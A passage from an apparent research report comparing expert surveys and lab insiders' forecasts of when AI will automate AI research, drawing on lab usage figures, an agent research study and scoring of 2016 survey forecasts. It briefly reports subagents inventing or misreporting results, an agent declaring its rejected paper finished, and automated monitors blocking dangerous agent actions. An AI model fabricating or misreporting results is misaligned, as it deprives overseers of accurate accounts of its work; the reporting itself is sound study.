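The disagreement looks smaller in probabilities than in dates. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so a consistent respondent would have given Clark's less demanding event at least 10% by then. Clark gives it 30%. Those forecasts differ considerably, but someone who held either one would not be very surprised by either outcome. The respondents also answered in October 2023, two and a half years before Clark wrote. Newer information may explain some of the difference, and an up-to-date survey might remove that part.

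Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), also find that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement. According to them, some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A person's employer is therefore a poor guide to what that person expects.

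### Insiders who expect slower progress

Some researchers at large AI companies think fully automated AI research is a long way off, or the wrong goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, wrote that self-improvement is "fraught with danger" and "may take time to fully achieve". They would rather build systems that do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They think this is safer and easier to achieve than removing the people.

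Their argument supports a later date only weakly, since they give no year and rely as much on safety as on difficulty. But it describes how AI could speed up research enormously while researchers keep their jobs. An ESPAI respondent with this scenario in mind could expect extremely capable systems by 2030 and still predict that AI researchers will be automated much later.

Despite its target, OpenAI cautions that as machines take over the easier parts of research, the parts they do worst will fill more of the researchers' time and hold back progress. Computing power may also become a tighter limit. The company therefore expects the overall pace of research to rise less than the amount of code its staff write or the number of experiments they run. If a few tasks remain hard to automate for long enough, its research department could become very productive and still need people.

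Several of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were similarly restrained. One objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly work one day, and expected something "much more gradual". Another thought that AI research might pass a threshold for automation and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A third thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go, and saw no other clear limit. They doubted that there would be a single dramatic moment to put a date on, though none of them denied that AI would do more of the research.

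### The same questions in companies and universities

The interviews by Field and colleagues are useful here because people in both settings answered the same questions. The interviewers invited 182 people and 25 agreed, a response rate of about 14%, close to the 2023 survey's. They found seven participants through publications on AI that improves AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal networks and recommendations. Some of those networks came from a training programme for AI safety researchers, so the sample probably has a larger share of people who worry about self-improving AI than the profession does.

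The interview plan had 14 main questions in three parts. In the first, Field and colleagues asked participants how they expected AI to speed up AI R&D, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and what milestones would signal one. They also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems start 2027 by doing research tasks under human direction and end up improving themselves faster than people can follow. The second part covered whether companies would release research-capable systems and whether participants' colleagues discussed the subject. The third covered risks and what governments or companies should do about them. None of the questions called for a year or a probability, so the study cannot show how many years separate the two groups.

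The definition was also very broad. Participants heard that a system for automating AI R&D is any AI system that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Field and colleagues deliberately loosened an earlier definition by Daniel Eth, which required a system that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading company. Eth's definition is close to the survey's definition of an automatable job, except for the condition on cost. A good coding assistant might meet the looser definition. A participant could therefore agree that automation was coming soon and mean only that researchers would soon use better tools.

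Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make other risks worse, because faster research speeds up the development of every dangerous ability along with the useful ones. In 17, they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The 20 included at least four of the nine academics, so the concern was not limited to the companies, although most of those who expressed little of it were academics.

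A person can call a risk urgent without thinking it is near. If preparation takes ten years and the danger might arrive in fifteen, it is sensible to start now. The fact that 20 out of 25 people called the risk urgent is therefore weak evidence of when they expect it, and it does not contradict a survey that forecasts a late date.

The groups differed more clearly over the route, with academics more often expecting major obstacles. The four former company employees held mixed views. Their views are of interest because they had seen the work from the inside and no longer depended on it for a salary, but four people are too few to support a conclusion. Only two participants in the whole sample clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, but participants in 16 interviews doubted explosive growth on technical grounds.

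Participants attributed the divide partly to what people at the companies and in universities feel free to discuss. Those at the companies said they regularly talked about self-improving AI and their leaders encouraged it. One former employee thought people there were influenced mainly by watching earlier objections fail, one after another, over several years. In universities, discussing the subject could damage a person's reputation. A PhD student mentioned the risk of being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. These accounts help explain why people hold their views but don't show which views are correct.

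Several company researchers said that strong believers in AI tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a gap between the two groups' forecasts even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate.

Geography may matter as well, though the evidence is thin. A professor in China said that people there mostly regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or many years away, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. Participants with European connections described similar doubts. In the first ESPAI round, however, respondents who had studied in Europe gave the earliest date of the three regional groups for automating AI researchers, so the evidence doesn't establish a consistent pattern of European caution.

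The gap could widen if companies keep their most advanced research systems internal, because academics would then be judging progress from weaker systems than the ones company researchers use every day. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. But in the detailed results, only ten of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep them internal. Four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

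The contrast between the groups comes from a small interview study, so a few different recruits or classifications could change it noticeably. The first author alone drew up the categories for the themes, and an AI system, Anthropic's Claude, sorted the participants into positions on the main questions.

Two participants gave rough dates. A company researcher used the task horizon, a measure developed by the nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. He assumed that the horizon would double every four months and thought five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a normal working week. That would be in the spring of 2027, counting from the interviews. The PhD student who doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas still expected that, within one or two years, AI would find ways to make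 the main stage of model training significantly more efficient. The two were about equally optimistic about the next two years of research, but they disagreed about whether AI could produce the rare ideas that change a field.

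## How much of an AI researcher's work AI systems do now

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic, and at OpenAI they work more hours than the research staff. People at both companies still supervise the work and approve the results. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) had expected roughly this division. They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

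It is harder to say how far the automation has gone. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned that the existing data came mostly from benchmarks, which may not reflect real research. Among other things, they proposed tracking capital's share of research spending. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures about their own staff's work, and a group of mostly academic researchers has given two real research questions to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools.

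### Anthropic's index

Both companies' figures draw on a list of tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The US government's O*NET catalogue is too coarse for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

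Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems automate.

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
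| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index based on this scale. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. That leaves about two-thirds of the work at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

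The survey's "unaided" condition corresponds to level 5, so by Anthropic's count none of the measured work meets it. The word "leads" can mislead, because at level 4 a person still makes the request, supervises the work and approves the result.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models do the rating. These records probably miss some of what people contribute, since a researcher who drops a bad idea on the way to work may never write it down. Epoch AI calls its scale "quite subjective". The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on whether a person's direction was "close" or "high-level", so two careful raters could disagree about many tasks near it.

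The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months also looks more sudden than the underlying change may have been. If the difficulty of tasks follows a bell curve and Claude's ability moves along it at a constant speed, a share of tasks Claude can lead that rises from 1% to 26% in the first six months reaches about 85% after another six. Steady improvement would make the share grow slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. By the same reasoning, a high share at level 4 would not show that level 5 was near, because that depends on how much harder it is to work without the supervisor.

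### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says it now has a "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. It also leaves out the work of defining the tasks, which is much of what makes research hard.

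Daily work has nevertheless changed a lot. At the start of the year, the median member of the research organization made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and someone at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

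Agent hours are a poor measure of output because they include time spent on tasks the agent fails to complete. Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

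The share of all such tasks that agents completed alone must be even smaller. If agents succeeded at a hypothetical 80% of them, they did fewer than 40% without help. The rate across a typical researcher's work is probably lower again, because OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear outcome and researchers presumably give agents the tasks they expect them to manage. However, some people may have stepped in to save time on a task the agent would eventually have finished.

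OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. Choosing an experiment takes one sentence and programming it takes thousands of lines, so planning would make up a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI gives better evidence when it states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

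### Two unpublished research questions

Outside researchers usually test agents on tasks that a program can score, or submit AI-written papers to conferences. Scored tasks leave out the open-ended part of research. Conference acceptance depends heavily on chance for many papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are accepted.

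In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and people who had spent months on the same questions graded the results.

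Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, further credit for GPU experiments, and full access to the web. It could start subagents, track its spending and send drafts to AI reviewers. The human authors stated the question without hinting at a promising approach.

Both papers were rejected. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1. Before the runs, twelve of the study's coauthors had given a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. They gave 60% to the easier goal of producing some finding of interest to the original authors, which the agents achieved.

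Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. However, the team published the reviews and scores, and the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers.

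To check that their software had not limited Claude's performance, the researchers repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Most of the same failures occurred again. They also argue that more time or money would have changed little, because the Claude agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. This argument doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

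### Choosing questions and designing experiments

No public test shows whether an AI system can choose a research question worth months of work. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the question themselves, as evaluators do in nearly every other evaluation of this kind.

Anthropic compared the next step that a model proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen, according to gentic.news's summary of the company's June 2026 post. The best model had the better suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If the comparison is fair, models already choose the next step somewhat better than the people whose sessions Anthropic examined. But a person had already decided what each session was about, and a series of sensible steps can still produce a paper that isn't useful.

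The agents in the NeurIPS test had a similar problem. Both original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents ran into trouble when an idea failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration, but it settled on a method after five and ignored the alternatives it had listed. The agent working on tables considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining 110 hours or so supporting the claim that no good detector existed.

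Both agents tested their ideas on data that were too small, artificial or hand-picked to show whether the ideas were right. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so when a weak test wrongly ruled it out, they moved on to a duller one. David Africa, one of the original authors, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better because it found a real dataset in which the data had shifted.

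Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of judgment and creative problem solving, though some of their coauthors blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion. The setup may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, so a negative result was an easy way to meet the requirement.

Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat people on such tasks. In one, by Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgments, a standard problem in alignment research. The agents improved on the human results, but the human effort in the comparison was limited and the scoring method was fixed in advance. In another, agents searching through training setups for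 a small language model beat the human baseline for speed.

These results support the professor interviewed by Field and colleagues who expected search to replace much of the need for deep ideas. How far they apply to work at a leading company depends on how much of that work consists of improving a metric someone has already chosen. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know this share, which matters a great deal for the forecasts.

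### Writing and running code

The evidence is strongest for engineering. In the NeurIPS test, the agents set up graphics chips, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. They solved every technical problem except one bug in the agent software, which Kirgis and colleagues fixed by hand. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

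Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026.

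Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up training code. According to Gaugr, the speed-up rose from 3 times to 52 times in less than a year. This shows that Claude can find improvements that take a good deal of technical skill. It doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster, because engineers have already removed most of the waste from code they use every day.

At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, apparently without moving to another channel. These declines are indirect evidence that AI systems now do some of this troubleshooting, but they are useful because nobody was trying to score well on these measures.

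The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company as Claude produces more code. The survey asked whether it is feasible for machines to work "unaided", and the use of human reviewers doesn't settle that, because a company might keep them out of caution after they had stopped being necessary. To find out whether they are still necessary, someone would have to compare reviewed with unreviewed code and count the serious errors that only people caught.

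### Interpreting results, writing papers and directing others

The agents in the NeurIPS test checked individual results carefully but were careless in drawing conclusions from them. When a check seemed to reverse its main finding, the agent working on tables rechecked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look stronger, although seven of eleven coauthors had expected them to cherry-pick. But the agent working on tables also tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

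AI reviewers spotted this mistake and many others. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show a general failure. But the reviewers listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper no longer overstated its findings but was uninteresting.

If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use them to train better researchers, as one of the lab researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. The test can't show whether they can, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning. One of the outside reviewing tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

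The papers were poor even by modest standards. NeurIPS would have rejected both without review because they exceeded its nine-page limit. The paper on personas had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, while the original paper had 15 figures there and cited 52. Reviewers found the prose dense and so full of qualifications that they struggled to see what the agent had done, even after the researchers asked for a more readable version.

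Other systems have written papers that reviewers judged good enough to accept. One of three manuscripts that the AI Scientist-v2 produced for a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. AI-written papers can therefore meet a conference's standard at least occasionally, but this is still short of the survey's standard for the whole job.

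Senior researchers also spend much of their time directing others. Agents already direct other agents, and Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which the agent in charge caught a subagent inventing or misreporting a result. The agents were worse at managing a project. One Claude agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected it again. Both agents forgot instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

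Anthropic operates on a much larger scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Automatic monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked some 20,000, or about one in 47,000. People reviewed only about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Anthropic evidently already leaves most of the work of supervising agents for dangerous behaviour to machines, but these figures don't show who decides what the agents work on. No one has published a test of whether an AI system can train a new colleague or persuade a sceptical one to change direction.

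### Whether research has become faster

If AI systems do so much of the engineering, research should be moving faster, and staff at the companies think it is. gentic.news reports that in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview.

There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, a section that relied on a similar staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it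 can do all of it.

Even an accurate estimate of output would not measure the pace of progress. Suppose a researcher spends half of the week writing code, and agents make that part four times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so by the formula given earlier, the whole week's work goes only 1.6 times faster. The code review bottleneck at Anthropic is an example. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

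In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic could have reported the same thing even if AI had made research 50% faster, which would matter a great deal over several years.

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR had unusually close access to the company and could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Outside readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, even though much of the removed evidence had several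 plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it.

People who have seen the internal data are uncertain about the speed-up, so it is hard to accept a confident figure from anyone else. Their uncertainty also weakens any claim that there has been no speed-up.

### What would pass the survey's test

The table applies two of the survey's conditions to each part of the job.

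| Part of the job | Unaided? | Better than AI researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No public test | No public test |
| Designing experiments | Yes, if someone supplies a score | Sometimes with a score; worse on the two open questions |
| Writing and running code | Often, though companies still review the code | Probably, on well-specified tasks |
| Interpreting results | Only for routine checks | Worse on the two open questions |
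| Writing the paper | Occasionally good enough for a conference | Worse in the two papers that experts graded |
| Directing others | Partly, when the others are agents | No public test with people |

AI systems come close to the survey's standard only in programming and running experiments, mainly when someone has specified the task. The other results are less settled than the table may suggest. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest models because the company had deliberately limited what Fable 5 would do in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer systems. If the companies' current internal models have better judgment than Opus 4.8, outsiders might not find out for some time.

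The cost of agents is probably not the reason people still do the job. At $600 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost about $150,000 over 250 working days, and the company presumably pays less than its customers do. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, the agents would cost $1.75 million over the same period, more than most researchers earn, but they may also do far more work than one person could. For now, OpenAI pays for the agents in addition to researchers' salaries.

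AI systems may not need to master every part of the job as people now do it. Epoch AI points out that they might not need to write memos summarizing their findings if they can share information in other ways, and that they might make progress by methods quite unlike human research. An agent that writes unreadable papers could then still replace a researcher, as long as the people or machines using its results can tell which are true.

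## How accurate earlier forecasts by each group have been

In 2016, ESPAI respondents gave 20 of 32 narrow tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible for AI within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026. The dates they gave for automating AI researchers are still decades away, so the task forecasts are the best available test of whether this group can predict AI progress. Lab insiders have a shorter and less systematic record, mostly of forecasts from the past few years.

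The respondents did not predict that all 20 tasks would become feasible on time. If the tasks had an average 60% chance of becoming feasible by 2026, a well-calibrated group would have expected 12 of them to be feasible by then.

### Scoring the 2016 answers

The main published scorings date from 2022 and 2023, partway through the ten years. Levermore (2023) judged that AI systems had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. He estimated from the respondents' median answers that they had expected about nine by then. Many of his judgments were close calls, so he gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number met.

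He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

The score is the average squared difference between the probability respondents gave a milestone and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if their predicted time to every milestone had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if it had been shorter by the same factor. Both scores are worse, so the group had the overall pace about right.

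It is less clear that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.22, almost as good. When Levermore randomly shuffled the respondents' forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the forecasts contained some information about the order. His method probably understates their skill a little, because he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated.

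Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a stricter test, counting a milestone only if someone had achieved it and made the result public. They found two that met this test by January 2022. The 2016 answers implied about four, with a plausible range of one to seven, so the gap is too small to show that the respondents were too optimistic.

In a third scoring, *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander found that six milestones had come earlier than the median respondent expected and six later. This even split is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the count was still missing some late milestones. In 2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could already be early but could not yet be late.

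The result also depends on which version of the forecast one grades. Alexander credits the respondents with predicting exactly the right year, 2023, for when AI could write good high-school history essays. That was the median among respondents who were given probabilities and asked to supply the years. The published aggregate, which Grace and colleagues calculated from both question framings, was 2026, three years too late.

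### Twelve milestones

In the table, the dates from 2016 and 2022 are the median answers of respondents who gave years. The two dates from 2023 are aggregate forecasts.

| Milestone | 50% date (survey round) | What has happened | How sure the verdict is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 (2016), 2027 (2022) | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in July 2019 | Met; fairly sure |
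| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Agent57 beat the human benchmark in 2020 | Disputed; Zhang and colleagues count it, Levermore and Alexander do not |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 (2016), 2025 (2022) | AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% on the European server in 2019 | Late by 2023; unclear since |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 (2016), 2024 (2022) | No program had done it by 2023 | Late, though no large laboratory seems to have tried hard |
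| Fold laundry like a shop employee | late 2021 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Companies have shown robots folding clothes | Late; matching speed and quality not established |
| Translate like a bilingual amateur | 2023 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Judges disagreed about ChatGPT in 2023; models have improved since | Probably met |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 (2016), 2025 (2022) | Judges disagreed in 2023; models have improved since | Very probably met |
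| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2026 (2016), 2025 (2022) | Coding models did this by 2021 | Met, unless their training data disqualify them |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 (2016), 2027 (2022) | OpenAI's Whisper came close to professionals in 2022 | Probably met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 (2016), 2027 (2022) | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper in November 2025 | Very probably met |
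| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 (2023) | Agents reproduce results when they have the original code | Close, but the test is easier than the milestone |
| Run a study and write a conference-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 (2023) | A few AI-written papers have passed review, some with human help | Arguable; not yet reliable |

The disputes are often about what a milestone's wording requires. AlphaStar beat nearly all online StarCraft players but not the very best. Levermore first counted the StarCraft milestone as met, then changed his mind after readers objected in the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Levermore, 2023), the forum version of his article. In the same discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts doubted that language models qualified for the Python milestone. The task was to write a sorting program from a specification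 and some examples, and the models had already seen such programs in training.

Other judgments about whether a forecast had come true rested on little evidence. Levermore asked three bilingual friends whether they translated web pages better than AI, and all three thought they did. A reader who ran a few quick tests of ChatGPT concluded the opposite. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists transcription as achieved, but his table for the 2022 survey lists it as not achieved. None of them ran a large comparison with human translators or typists, which would settle these questions.

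The Angry Birds forecast is hard to score because ESPAI respondents judged what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, and the leading laboratories seem not to have made it a priority. Zhang and colleagues note that academic groups, which typically have less computing power, had won the annual Angry Birds contest in most years. Levermore guessed there was a 40 to 50% chance that top laboratories would have met two of four neglected milestones, including Angry Birds and laundry, if they had tried a year earlier. Scoring the forecasts only on what has happened therefore makes them look more optimistic than they were.

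Levermore also noticed that AI had advanced faster than forecast in writing and programming, and more slowly than forecast in games and robotics. AI researchers mostly write and program, so if the same error affected the job forecasts, respondents dated the automation of AI researchers too late relative to that of surgeons.

The most striking miss was the forecast for the Putnam competition. In 2016 the median respondent expected a machine to take 35 years to match the best entrants, but it took between nine and ten. By 2022 the median date had moved to 2027, which was nearly right. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported its own model's score of 118 points, but the best human score that year was 90, so even a much harsher grader would probably have found that the model matched the best entrants.

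### Later answers and repeat respondents

Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than the median respondent predicted in 2022, even though six more years of progress should have made the tasks easier to date. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some of the milestones had happened before the survey. Respondents dated the poker milestone to 2027, eight years after Pluribus, although AI Impacts had kept it in the questionnaire only so that the rounds would match.

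Respondents expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, but Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT first met them about three months after the survey closed. People may assume that a question about the future has an answer in the future, which could excuse the previous answers but not these five.

Alexander also reports that no milestone came later than predicted, but this doesn't show whether the forecasts were biased, because he wrote in 2023, when nearly all the predicted dates were still ahead. How early the milestones came is better evidence. If respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived before the dates by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of arriving.

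He suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give roughly the same number whenever someone asks. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, and if they had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, no date would have moved. The median milestone moved three years later. Respondents who gave the same number each time could look accurate in 2016, when a problem that sounded six years away really was, and badly wrong in 2022, when such a problem was months away.

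Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern, with later respondents giving later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks tracked from 2016. A later date was a reasonable correction for tasks that AI had still not mastered, such as laundry folding, but a mistake for poker. The 15 tasks therefore include some where respondents had learned that robotics is difficult and others where they overlooked what software could already do.

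Zhang and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction between those two rounds. In autumn 2019 and March 2020 they surveyed authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2016. The new respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 question was stricter, asking when a milestone would be publicly achieved rather than when it would become feasible. Forecasts for narrow tasks thus seem to have moved earlier by 2019 and later again by 2022, while AI systems were steadily improving.

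The two surveys overlap only in part. Zhang and colleagues combined answers by taking the median shape and scale of the fitted curves, while AI Impacts averages the probabilities. Such differences could explain part of the reversal. Even so, these dates show little sign of a group that was steadily learning how fast AI advances.

For their 2019 study, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that the researchers could match with their earlier ones. The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Their expected wait grew from 46 years in 2016 to 57 years in 2019.

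With only 49 respondents, the change was not statistically significant, and it appeared mainly among those asked to give probabilities for set years. It is still some evidence against the argument that respondents would move steadily closer to the insiders' views if surveyed repeatedly, since this group had seen the first large language models arrive and, if anything, had become more sceptical. A separate sample of new respondents in 2019 put human-level AI, under a somewhat easier definition, in 2060.

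### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A newer panel lets readers check experts' forecasts within months. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys more than 300 experts on AI, economics and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the American public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

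The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists, a condition that summaries easily omit. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening. If it does, the median expert expects AGI by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which on these figures happens around 2057. This is a rough calculation, since it combines medians from two separate questions.

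The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These occupations include AI researcher. The definition leaves out the last tenth of the tasks and allows a higher cost than ESPAI does, but it requires the system to outperform a very good researcher and to meet the same standard in all other office jobs.

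Nobody can score that forecast yet, but the panel's short-term forecasts already look too low. The institute asked how long METR's task horizon would be by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's end-of-year forecast and within 20 minutes of the experts'.

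A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every seven months. Sarma and colleagues cite a pace close to that since 2019, so the median expert seems to have expected the old trend to continue. A forecaster who assumed the four-month doubling that some company researchers had in mind would have predicted more than six hours.

The median expert predicted that AI systems would be able to do tasks of eight hours or more in 2030. At the pace implied by the same group's forecast for 2026, they would reach that point in autumn 2027. The experts either expected progress to slow sharply or answered two related questions without comparing them, as ESPAI respondents did when asked about jobs and tasks.

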